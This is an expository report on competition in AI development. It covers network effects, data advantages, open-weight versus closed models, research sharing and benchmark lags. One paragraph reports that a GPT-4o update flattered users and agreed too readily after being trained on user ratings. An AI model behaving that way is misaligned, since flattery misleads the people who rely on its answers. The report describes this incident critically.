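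Suppose the technologies are two computer programs, and writers and programmers arrive equally often. Each person who adopts a program adds 2 points to its value for everyone who chooses it later.

| Customer | Starting value of A | Starting value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | 15 | 10 |
| Programmer | 2 | 15 |

At first, writers choose A and programmers choose B. Once A is seven adopters ahead, its extra 14 points outweigh the 13 by which programmers prefer B, so programmers choose A too. From then on, everyone chooses A and its lead grows. B needs a lead of just three adopters to win over the writers, because its extra 6 points outweigh the 5 by which they prefer A.

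Until one program wins, each new writer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead over B by one. A wins if its lead rises by seven before it falls by three, which has a probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 7), or 30 per cent. Everyone then ends up with the program that is worse for the writers as a group, since A's average starting value is 8.5 and B's is 12.5. Once A is far ahead, a small subsidy for B changes nobody's choice.

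An inferior design can also win without luck. Suppose all customers are alike, A starts at 10 points and gains 1 with each adopter, and B starts at 8 and gains 2. The first customer chooses A, which makes A even more attractive to the next, and nobody tries B. After 30 adopters, A is worth 40 points, but B would have been worth 68. Popularity improves the winning design, but customers have settled on the one that improves more slowly.

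Arthur thought something like this might have happened to the steam car, which Hanson cited as an odd early design. Petrol cars gained a decisive edge in the United States between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were temporarily better than the steam models. Arthur cited later engineering studies suggesting that steam might have been as good or better with equal development. Economists still dispute how often markets make such lasting mistakes.

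Popularity does not always produce a single winner. Two technologies can share a market if the gains from adoption run out or if they suit different users. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted until the 1920s because they worked best with different grades of cotton. Arthur assumed that nobody owned the technologies. The owner of a better design can cut its price to win early customers, which makes the design less likely to lose by chance.

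### When learning from users protects a leader

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, added owners and prices. In their model, an established company and an entrant compete for the same customers in each period. A product's value to a customer is s + f(N), where s is its starting quality and f(N) is what its maker has learned from the N earlier periods in which it made sales. Learning usually reaches a limit.

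What matters is the value of a company's present and future learning, L:

L = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δf(N + 1) + δ²f(N + 2) + …]

L is a weighted average of what the company will have learned by each period if it keeps winning customers. The weight δ, between zero and one, is how much the next period counts compared with the present one. The entrant wins if its s + L is at least as large as the established company's.

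Suppose the two products start with the same quality and the established company has learned all it can, which is worth 10 points. The entrant has learned nothing, but its better algorithm would gain 4 points from each period of sales, up to 20. If δ is 0.9, the entrant's L is 14.7 and it wins. It can afford to sell at a loss at first because the customers it attracts will make its product much better. If δ is 0.5, its L is 3.9 and it loses.

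A less capable entrant, which gains 2 points a period and can reach only 10, has an L of 7.4 even when δ is 0.9, so it needs a starting product at least 2.6 points better than the established company's. Those 2.6 points are the whole advantage of having learned first, much less than the 10 points the established product leads by when the entrant arrives.

This result depends on prices. If both products had to be free, and neither company could pay people to use its product, customers would compare the products as they are now. Even an entrant with the better algorithm would then need to start with a product 10 points better. An entrant that could learn more from the same users may therefore still find it hard to displace a popular free chatbot.

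Whose experience improves the product also matters. Google Maps learns across users, because one driver's journey improves the traffic forecast for others. A smart thermostat learns mostly about its own household, which makes that household less likely to switch but does little to attract new customers. A service that learns in both ways is best protected from competitors. Its users want to keep the version adapted to them, so they also prefer the service that will attract the most future users, because it will learn the most. A chatbot that remembers a person's projects and also trains on everyone's conversations would combine both kinds of learning.

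*Is knowledge power?*, a later article by Hagiu and Wright for a general audience, explains why many data advantages are weak. Makers of smart televisions can record what people watch, but buyers care more about the picture. Thermostats learn a household's habits quickly, so a new competitor soon catches up. Competitors can also buy similar data or copy an improvement they can see. For example, speech-recognition software had to learn each user's voice until developers trained general systems on existing recordings and many companies could offer them.

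Rare cases can make a data advantage last. A driver-assistance system might reach 90 per cent accuracy after a moderate number of miles but need far more to reach 99.99 per cent, and that difference determines whether people can trust it with their lives. An AI agent that works alone for hours has a similar problem, because one unusual mistake can spoil the whole task.

Making the leader share its data with competitors can raise prices, according to a model by Hagiu and Wright. An entrant that expects to receive the leader's data later has less reason to offer low prices now to collect its own. The leader then faces less competition and can charge more. If the entrant's product is already good enough, customers can lose more from the higher prices than they later gain from better products. Even so, the total benefit to customers and companies together does not fall in the model.

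### How much extra data helps

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, studied whether more data improved Amazon's forecasts of demand for the products it sells. The forecasts for a product improved as Amazon gathered a longer sales history, though each extra period helped less than the one before. Adding more products to the same category barely improved them. The forecasts also got better over the years for reasons other than the amount of data, probably because Amazon introduced better models and technology.

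Search engines are closer to AI services, because each click is evidence of whether a result was useful. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that Cliqz, a small German search engine, ran for the study in April 2020. The experiment used 5,000 queries from five groups, ranging from the most popular to the rarest. Cliqz answered each query with the same algorithm at 12 data levels, using from 0.1 per cent to all of its data about past searches. Two research assistants and 563 online workers then rated results for 493 of the queries without knowing which search engine had produced them.

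For popular queries, result quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20 per cent of its data, and the results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was still rising when Cliqz used all its data, and it remained well below Google's. Each rare query came up only about once a week, but together they accounted for 74 per cent of searches. Cliqz counted only searches by people who had its software, so some queries that were rare in its records may have been common on Google.

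The experiment shows that Cliqz lacked useful data, but not that more data would have made it as good as Google. It probably understates how much data matters, because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm for each amount of data, and because removing data in exact proportion left out the random errors that a small sample would contain.

Sen (2024) and two colleagues ran a larger experiment to measure what a small search engine gains from a leader's data. The search engine, in China, used the market leader's search suggestions to help produce its own. For 108 days, they randomly divided more than 2.3 million users into a group with this help and a group without it. Klein and colleagues report that removing the help reduced clicks on the suggestions by 4.6 per cent.

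Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated what would happen if Google had to give its search and click data to Microsoft's Bing. They followed 43,991 queries that were new to Bing and measured how often users clicked the top result as searches accumulated. To separate the effect of learning from other changes, they used only the changes in click rate that came from Bing putting a different result first. Each doubling of the number of searches added roughly the same amount, so the benefit of each additional search shrank quickly. They estimate that with Google's data, the share of Bing searches in which users click the top result would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent.

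Two services can differ in quality on such a curve and still improve at the same pace. Suppose both start on the same day and one collects nine times as much data each week. The larger service is always a little over three doublings ahead. But between week 10 and week 20, both services double their data, so both improve by the same amount. After the early weeks, wide use gives the larger service a lasting lead in quality, but that lead does not grow.

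Allcott and colleagues also tested whether users would notice better results. They recruited 2,354 people and recorded their searches through a browser extension. When they offered Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58 per cent accepted, and a third of those chose to keep Bing afterwards. For some of these users the extension reversed the order of Bing's results. People rated the results as worse, but Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

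In a simulation by Allcott and colleagues, Google keeps 88.9 per cent of the American desktop market after sharing its click data. If people knew how good both search engines were, paid attention and could switch without effort, Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 per cent. Allcott and colleagues call the data-sharing estimate speculative. It comes from new queries and covers only click data, so it leaves out Google's other advantages. But it suggests that a company can keep most of a market for reasons unrelated to how fast its product improves.

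### AI models that learn from their users

Programming assistants show how AI systems can learn from use. In September 2025 the company behind Cursor described how it trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day. The company trained new versions on users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions, and could release a new version and collect fresh data within two hours.

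In the company's example, the model gains 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one, and gets nothing for making none. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average score for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of being accepted.

Cursor's new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but dismissed fewer bad ones. The model did improve from use, though much of the gain may have come from learning when to make a suggestion rather than from writing better code. The result also doesn't show that Cursor needed so many users. A competitor with a hundredth of its traffic would still have four million requests a day to learn from.

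User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had kept the tendency in check. Users often reward an answer because it pleases them, so ratings from more users only give a company more evidence of what users like.

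People disagree about how much this data will matter. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, argues that market power in AI increasingly comes from controlling how new data arises, more than from owning a large collection of old data. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2025) notes that developers trained many leading models on public data, but that more complex models may need more feedback from people. A laboratory can generate millions of programming tests without any customers because a computer can check the results. But it has no equally easy way to find out whether a business report was useful to the person who asked for it.

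### Who benefits from wide use

Closed systems can be widely used. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that ChatGPT, which is closed, had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, who sent about 18 billion messages a week. Closed models also handled most of the work on OpenRouter in mid-2025. If improvement depends on learning from use, companies with closed models currently have the advantage.

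Owners of closed services also see more of what their users do, because they can usually record requests and reactions, subject to their privacy rules. The developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use it on their own computers, and if people pay a hosting firm to run it, that firm holds any records of use. An open-weight model could therefore become the most popular in the world while its developer received less data than a smaller closed competitor.

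Open-weight developers get a different kind of help, because outsiders can examine and change their models, and some publish what they find. After Microsoft released the weights of its Phi-4 model, the developers of Unsloth, a tool for fine-tuning, found mistakes in the settings that mark where an answer ends. Microsoft adopted their corrections in January 2025. A user of a closed model might have noticed that its answers ran on too long, but could not have found the cause.

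Outsiders also build the software that runs open models. One such program, vLLM, began at the University of California, Berkeley. Its creators reported in 2023 that it could serve two to four times as many requests as earlier systems on the same hardware. DeepSeek built its own serving system on an early copy of vLLM. By April 2025 DeepSeek had changed that copy so much that it decided against releasing the whole system, and said it would contribute reusable parts to public projects instead. DeepSeek had benefited from shared work, but then ran into the same difficulty that Google had with its private version of Linux.

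The number of contributions is a poor measure of how much they help. Most of the 150,000 or more Qwen derivatives that Xu and colleagues cite probably just adapt the original to a particular task, language or computer. Such adaptations make Qwen more useful but don't help Alibaba train a better model. If one in a thousand derivatives contained an idea that Alibaba could use in its next model, that would still be 150 ideas, but Alibaba would have to find them. A closed company, by contrast, chooses the format of its usage records and can use them directly in training.

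Complements can also help a closed system. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI systems to outside tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. Developers can write a connection once and use it with many models. Anthropic benefited from developers' work while keeping its models closed. Open models benefited too, because anyone can use the standard.

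This kind of compatibility weakens lock-in. vLLM accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so a program written for OpenAI's models can often switch to an open one with few changes. Hagiu and Wright conclude in *Data-enabled learning* that network effects based on data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to trap customers. A business that sends requests through a service such as OpenRouter can change models within a day, and its usage then moves to the new model.

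A developer can try to get both usage data, by running a popular service, and outside work on its model, by releasing the weights, as Alibaba and DeepSeek do. But the service and the weights compete for the same customers, because a customer who downloads the weights no longer needs the service.

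## Whether sharing makes everyone try the same ideas

People who see one another's results tend to build on whatever works best at the moment, and may never try an alternative that would have turned out better. When they work in isolation, they try different ideas, and one of them may find something the others would have missed. The break-even model leaves out this possible advantage of isolation because it counts how many improvements a project can use but not how different they are.

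### A landscape with several peaks

One can picture the possible solutions to a problem as a landscape where similar solutions are close together and better ones are higher. Someone who improves a design in small steps is like a hiker in fog who keeps walking uphill until every step leads down. Such a hiker always reaches the top if there is only one peak, but can get stuck on a low peak if there are several.

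Suppose ten projects start at random places on a landscape with two peaks, one higher than the other, and each has a 20 per cent chance of starting on the slopes of the higher peak. If all ten quickly move to the current leader's position, and the leader's early height is unrelated to which peak it is climbing, they have only a 20 per cent chance of reaching the higher peak. If each climbs alone, the chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent.

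A project working alone, though, has an expected height of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 metres, the same as if everyone had copied the leader. If the projects search separately and then share what they found, the expected height for all ten rises to about 96 metres. The argument therefore favours separate searchers who eventually share, and gives little support to a single project that isolates itself permanently. It also depends on early results being a poor guide to which peak is higher. If the early leader is usually on the higher peak, copying it saves time and sacrifices little expected height.

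### Simulated researchers

In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups working on a problem with many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve. Each member copied its best-performing contact if that contact had a better solution, and otherwise tried a small change to its own. Groups in which good solutions spread quickly improved faster at first but ended up with worse solutions than groups in which they spread slowly.

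The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a different danger, that everyone will give up on a good idea because of a few unlucky results. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives the example of four medical researchers choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one that is better. They put the probability that the new one is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent, so only the last two test it. Each gets a disappointing result, which has a 60 per cent chance of occurring if the new treatment is worse and a 40 per cent chance if it is better.

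If everyone sees both results, the most optimistic researcher's odds fall from 0.66 ÷ 0.34, or 1.94, to 1.94 × (0.4 ÷ 0.6)² = 0.86, a probability of 46 per cent. All four now prefer the old treatment, and since further work on it gives them no information about the new one, they never discover their mistake. If the optimist had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at 56 per cent and run another test.

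Zollman then simulated small groups with random starting beliefs. Groups in which everyone saw every result made up their minds fastest but were wrong most often. Groups arranged in a ring, where each member saw only two neighbours' results, were slower but more reliable. Among all the possible networks of six people, four of the five most reliable had so few links that removing any one link would have split the group in two.

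This result depends heavily on the numbers used in the simulations. In Zollman's, the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. A researcher would need about 250,000 trials to make the typical random error as small as that difference. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports reruns of the simulations with larger differences, larger groups and more trials per round. Fewer links improved reliability only when there were few researchers, each collected little data at a time, and the two treatments were almost equally good. Otherwise, having fewer links only slowed everyone down.

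By this standard, AI laboratories risk little by sharing a training method that saves 20 per cent of the computing power, since repeated tests on small models will usually show whether it works. The risk is greater for an idea that helps only in very large models. Few laboratories can test it, each can afford only a few attempts, and one expensive failure that everybody hears about could discourage the whole field from pursuing it.

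### Experiments with people

The first large test on people contradicted the simulations. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 searched a map for the most rewarding spot. The map had several peaks and other features that should have favoured slow communication. Groups that shared information did better than people searching independently, and those in which information spread fastest did best.

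Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, got the opposite result with a different task. They asked 144 students, in groups of six, to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Certain combinations produced a new ingredient, which made better combinations possible. Groups could progress along two paths, A and B, but after three steps on either path, they needed the third new ingredient from both to go further.

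In half of the 24 groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each of the 72 trials. The other 12 groups each split into three pairs, which worked separately for the first 36 trials. After that, members took turns visiting another pair for three trials at a time.

| Share of groups that found | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| Third ingredient on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Third ingredient on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
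| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but on average their remedies had stopped improving by trial 35. Every partly connected group that found both ingredients later combined them. But separation did not guarantee variety. In three of the 12 partly connected groups, all three pairs happened to take the same path, as many as one would expect if each pair had chosen by coin toss.

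Derex and Boyd attribute the conflict to a difference between the tasks. On Mason and Watts's map, a player could jump from any spot to any other, so someone stuck on a low peak could still find a higher one by chance and tell the rest. In the remedy task, a player could reach the later ingredients only through the earlier ones. Once a group had advanced along path A, the first steps along path B scored worse than what the group already had, so nobody took them.

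Some AI ideas take much longer to test than others. A laboratory can try a new optimiser in its existing system next week, but a fundamentally different kind of neural network may need years of small improvements before it can compete with a Transformer that has already had them.

The effect of sharing also depends on how people use the information. *What Makes Groups Successful?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study in which fast communication helped groups whose members followed the majority but harmed groups whose members copied the best performer. In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) simulated groups whose members could either copy a colleague's solution or ask colleagues with different skills how to improve their own. When members only copied, a group arranged in a line did better than a fully connected one, as Lazer and Friedman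 would have expected. The fully connected group did better when members only asked for help.

In the same simulations, on landscapes with many peaks, a fully connected group that only copied raised its average, but its best solution was worse than the best among people who worked entirely alone. By analogy, a laboratory that replaces its own design with a rival's is copying, while one that uses a published method to improve its own design is doing something closer to asking for help. Sharing methods in this way spreads an improvement without reducing the number of designs.

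*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports the experiment closest to AI development, a series of 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists worked on complex statistical models. The groups with slower communication consistently found better solutions. Participants adopted a new solution only if it was better than the one they had, which makes it hard to move on from a mediocre solution that small changes can't improve.

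### A contest with open and hidden code

None of these experiments tested whether people work less hard when rivals can use their results. *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) measured both effort and variety in a programming contest. Contestants had two weeks to solve a problem from Harvard Medical School by writing a program to identify which gene segments made up each of 100,000 genetic sequences. An automatic test scored every submission for speed and accuracy.

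The 733 people who signed up were members of TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Boudreau and Lakhani divided them at random into three groups with similar skill ratings. In one group, everyone could read each submission as soon as its author sent it in. In another, the code stayed hidden until the contest ended, though contestants could see each other's scores. The third group began with hidden code and switched to open code after a week.

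Each group had $1,000 in prizes a week. In the hidden group all of it went to the five highest scorers. In the open group the highest scorers received half, and the rest went to the people whose code they said they had used.

| | Hidden until the end | Hidden for one week, then open | Open throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
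| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score that the top tenth reached | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Openness clearly reduced participation. Active contestants in the open group made three submissions each on average, compared with seven in the hidden group. They also reported working 10 hours instead of 14, although only 60 per cent answered the question about hours. Less effort may not explain the whole drop in submissions. A contestant who can read other people's programs has less need to test ideas by submitting them, and may also delay a submission to avoid helping competitors. Of the 33 active contestants in the open group, 30 read other people's code, and they looked at 34 programs each on average.

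*Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2022) presents an economic model in which people who can learn from their neighbours' successes do fewer experiments of their own, so the group learns less as its members become more connected. Each person is still best off with a moderate number of connections, because discoveries also have to spread.

To measure variety, three experts identified ten basic techniques in the submissions and counted each combination of them as a separate approach. The open group tried 19 approaches and the hidden group 27. Part of that gap must be because the open group made fewer than a third as many submissions. But its submissions were also more concentrated on a few approaches. By a standard measure, they were as concentrated as an even split among about seven approaches, compared with about ten for the hidden group.

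The open group still produced by far the best program. Its contestants' scores mostly rose together and stayed close to the best score so far, while scores in the hidden group rose and fell largely independently. Every submission in the open group used an approach from the better half of those tried in the contest, ranked by the highest score anyone achieved with each. Early scores seem to have been a good guide to which approach could score highest, so the open group lost little by giving up the others. Sharing mainly helped the strongest contestants, since the open group's median score was slightly lower than the hidden group's.

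The results on effort and variety are more trustworthy than the result on quality. Only one group worked under each rule, so a single exceptional programmer could have raised the best score, especially where everyone else could build on that person's work. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against assuming that open groups will do better on other problems. The group that switched after a week offers some reassurance, because its figures for participation, variety and best score all fall between those of the other two groups.

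The hidden group resembles today's closed AI laboratories, which publish their models' test scores but not their methods. The open group's rewards have no real equivalent in AI, because a laboratory that benefits from a rival's published method owes the rival nothing. Openness might therefore reduce effort more in AI than it did in the contest.

### Whether AI research has converged

Leading AI projects have converged on similar designs, and nearly all of them use Transformers. Widespread copying could explain this, but so could the Transformer being the best design anyone has found. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing which alternatives laboratories tried, how much effort they put into them and why they stopped, but laboratories seldom publish their failures. Comparing finished models is less informative, because two models may give similar answers even if their developers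 explored quite different methods. The models may have learned from much the same text, or one may have been distilled from the other.

A laboratory that practises one-way secrecy, reading others' work without publishing its own, can follow the current best method as closely as an open laboratory does. It tries new approaches only if it ignores what others have found or if they have stopped publishing. The exploration argument therefore supports temporary full isolation much better than it supports one-way secrecy.

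Computer chess had the kind of variety that helped Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups. Stockfish eventually combined its own search with ideas from AlphaZero and shogi. But these three lines of work stayed apart mostly because people were working on different games, with different hardware and goals, and two of the three were public all along. Openness also doesn't necessarily prevent unusual ideas. Brunborg's came from the NanoGPT speed-run, a contest in which everyone could read the record-holder's code.

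### Sharing later or in part

Permanent isolation wastes the variety it creates, because nobody can combine discoveries that remain secret. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) describes a related problem in a later model. Either limited information or stubborn beliefs could keep a group from settling on an option too early, but a group with both never agreed on the better option. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* likewise warns that mechanisms that preserve variety can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

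The best arrangement is probably between full sharing and isolation. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) concluded in *Divide and conquer* that groups accumulate the most innovations when they are moderately divided. For AI, that could mean a few clusters of laboratories that share freely within each cluster and occasionally exchange results with other clusters. In the simulations by Akçakır and colleagues, well-connected groups got the benefits of both kinds of communication by first helping one another improve their separate solutions and later copying the best one. Laboratories could similarly publish tools and general methods at once but wait before releasing complete designs.

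A delay should last long enough to reveal how well an unfamiliar approach can work. In the programming contest, hiding work for one week preserved nearly all of the participation and variety, but the group's best program scored 17 points lower than the open group's. Early scores there were a good guide to which approaches would work, so waiting hurt results and had little benefit. A delay makes more sense for a new kind of neural network that starts worse than the Transformer and needs time to improve. DeepMind's six-month embargo has a commercial purpose, but it could also give new approaches time to improve if other laboratories used those months to pursue their own ideas and DeepMind then published.

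## How long a closed laboratory's lead lasts

A six-month embargo such as DeepMind's protects a method only if rivals do not work it out themselves in that time. Outsiders cannot see when a rival acquires a method, but they can test finished models. Most estimates of a closed laboratory's lead therefore measure how many months the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

### How to calculate a lag

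Researchers measure the lag between an open-weight model and the first closed model that scored as high on the same tests as the time between their releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

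By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows daily until a better open model comes out, so the lag measured on release day is always lower than the lag on an average day.

A lag measures how long ago a closed laboratory reached the score its rivals have now. The laboratory's lead is the time rivals will take to reach its current score. The best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and the length of that lead won't be known until a rival reaches 368. After a closed laboratory makes an unusually large advance, the lag can be short even if the lead is long.

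### Why estimates range from three to ten months

In October 2025 Epoch AI measured how many months the best open models trailed the best closed ones at each level of its capability index, which combines many benchmarks. The average was 3.5 months (90 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch AI summarised as about three months. The gap sometimes closed completely. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model from July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

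For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day of the year and found the last date on which the closed leader was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. It would be six months if the open model had to score higher outright rather than tie statistically. The increase from 3.5 months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because it is small compared with the uncertainty in the earlier figure and the two calculations average over different things.

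The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. In 2026 researchers measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same, using 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Scores on public tests can be inflated when developers train their models on closely similar tasks or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. The private figure may be slightly too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform worse than the original.

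Lags also differ by skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and found that it matched closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it comes from fewer tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

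In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the newer GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. It had also found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Estimate | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 without statistical ties |
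| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public questions | 4–6 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Private questions | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | About 3 months |

Open models that run on modest hardware lag by more than any of these figures. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

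Researchers also disagree about the trend. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. SemiAnalysis, however, found that open models now catch up faster. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, but 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which SemiAnalysis treats as the start of the current era of AI agents.

Both findings can be right, because open models can match the first closed model of each era sooner and still be just as far behind the newest one. SemiAnalysis timed how long they took to match the first. Leading laboratories now release newer models more often, with OpenAI and Anthropic releasing one every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with one every 120 days in the era before.

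The same lag in months can also mean different gaps in ability. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates, a four-month lag means the leader can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(4 ÷ 5.5)). If it doubled every ten months, the leader could handle tasks only about 1.3 times as long.

### What unreleased models hide

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can use. Epoch AI warns that leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its figure may understate the true gap.

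Even a newly released model may be months old. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, according to SemiAnalysis. If Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, customers waited 114 days for Claude Fable 5, the first model of that class on general sale.

Open developers also take time to release what they have trained. Their real lag behind what closed laboratories have privately is therefore the public lag, plus the closed laboratory's release delay, minus the open developer's. With a public lag of three months, a closed delay of four months and an open delay of one month, the real lag would be six months. Nobody outside the companies knows the delays for most models.

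### Computing power and "secret sauce"

Closed laboratories could be ahead because they have better secret methods or because they have more chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these explanations. They collected data on 809 language models, most of them open-weight, released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and estimated the computation used to train it as six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens.

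They then fitted this equation:

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

Here y is the score, adjusted for guessing, and C is the computing power. The period term measures progress that all developers shared by a given date. The developer term, called secret sauce in the paper, measures how much better one company's models do than other models with the same computing power and release period. The model term is whatever remains. Ten times the computing power adds 0.79 to the right-hand side, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

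Dividing any of the other terms by 0.79 and raising ten to the result gives the equivalent multiple of computing power. The shared progress between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, was worth 0.69, so it had the same effect as multiplying computing power by 10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79), or about 7.5. The estimates place all of that gain before July 2024 and none afterwards, perhaps because developers were putting their newest methods into reasoning models, which the study left out.

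Across all 809 models, computing power explained 32 per cent of the differences in score, the developer 14 per cent and shared progress about 7 per cent, while the remaining 47 per cent was specific to individual models. Even within one company, models near the bottom of the efficiency range would have needed 41 times as much computing power to do as well as models near the top.

The results differ at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues broke down the improvement from Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. They did the same for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15 per cent, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The figures are changes in the left-hand side of the equation, and one column does not add up exactly because of rounding.

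| Source of the change | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much computing power as Llama 2 70B, which alone would more than account for its higher score. Minitron 4B scored slightly better than Flan UL2 with a fiftieth of the computing power, and shared progress and private techniques contributed about equally to that result. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company or country is unlikely to stay ahead without superior access to computing power, and that private techniques mostly help developers make small models cheaply.

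The developer term measures skill more than secrecy. Microsoft and Nvidia, which publish the weights of many small models, had by far the largest advantages, each equivalent to about 60 times the computing power of a small developer. The same conversion gives about 10 times for OpenAI and 9 times for Anthropic, but both estimates are too uncertain to distinguish from no advantage. DeepSeek's advantage was 2.3 times. The term also includes the benefit of learning from a larger "teacher" model, whose training does not count towards the student's computing power. For example, Nvidia made Minitron 4B by shrinking and distilling a larger model.

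Secret methods could also matter more than the study implies. A technique that a company uses only in its newest model would count as specific to that model, not to the company. Keeping tens of thousands of chips working together on one training run takes private engineering knowledge, but the equation attributes the result to computing power. Closed laboratories do not publish the size of their largest models, so Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates for 16 models. Computing power was still the dominant factor at the frontier when they excluded those models.

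The largest omission is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The method behind them was the most valuable secret of 2024. When the researchers added the ten reasoning models they had excluded, including o1, computing power accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, but was still the largest factor.

### How private improvements escape

Researchers who change employers carry secrets with them, as when they move from DeepMind to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. A laboratory's hiring and publications can also reveal what it is working on. Before releasing o1, OpenAI recruited Noam Brown, known for poker programs that search ahead, and published a paper on rewarding each step of a model's reasoning. SemiAnalysis counts both as signs that OpenAI was working on reasoning.

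Laboratories have since made their papers a less useful source of clues. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither, citing competition and safety. Google adopted its rule that products come before papers the same year, and DeepMind's embargo followed. The effect is visible in Epoch AI's records, which include estimates of the training computation for most leading Chinese open-weight models of 2025, with many of the estimates rated "likely" or better. The records mostly list the figure as unknown for closed models of the same year, such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

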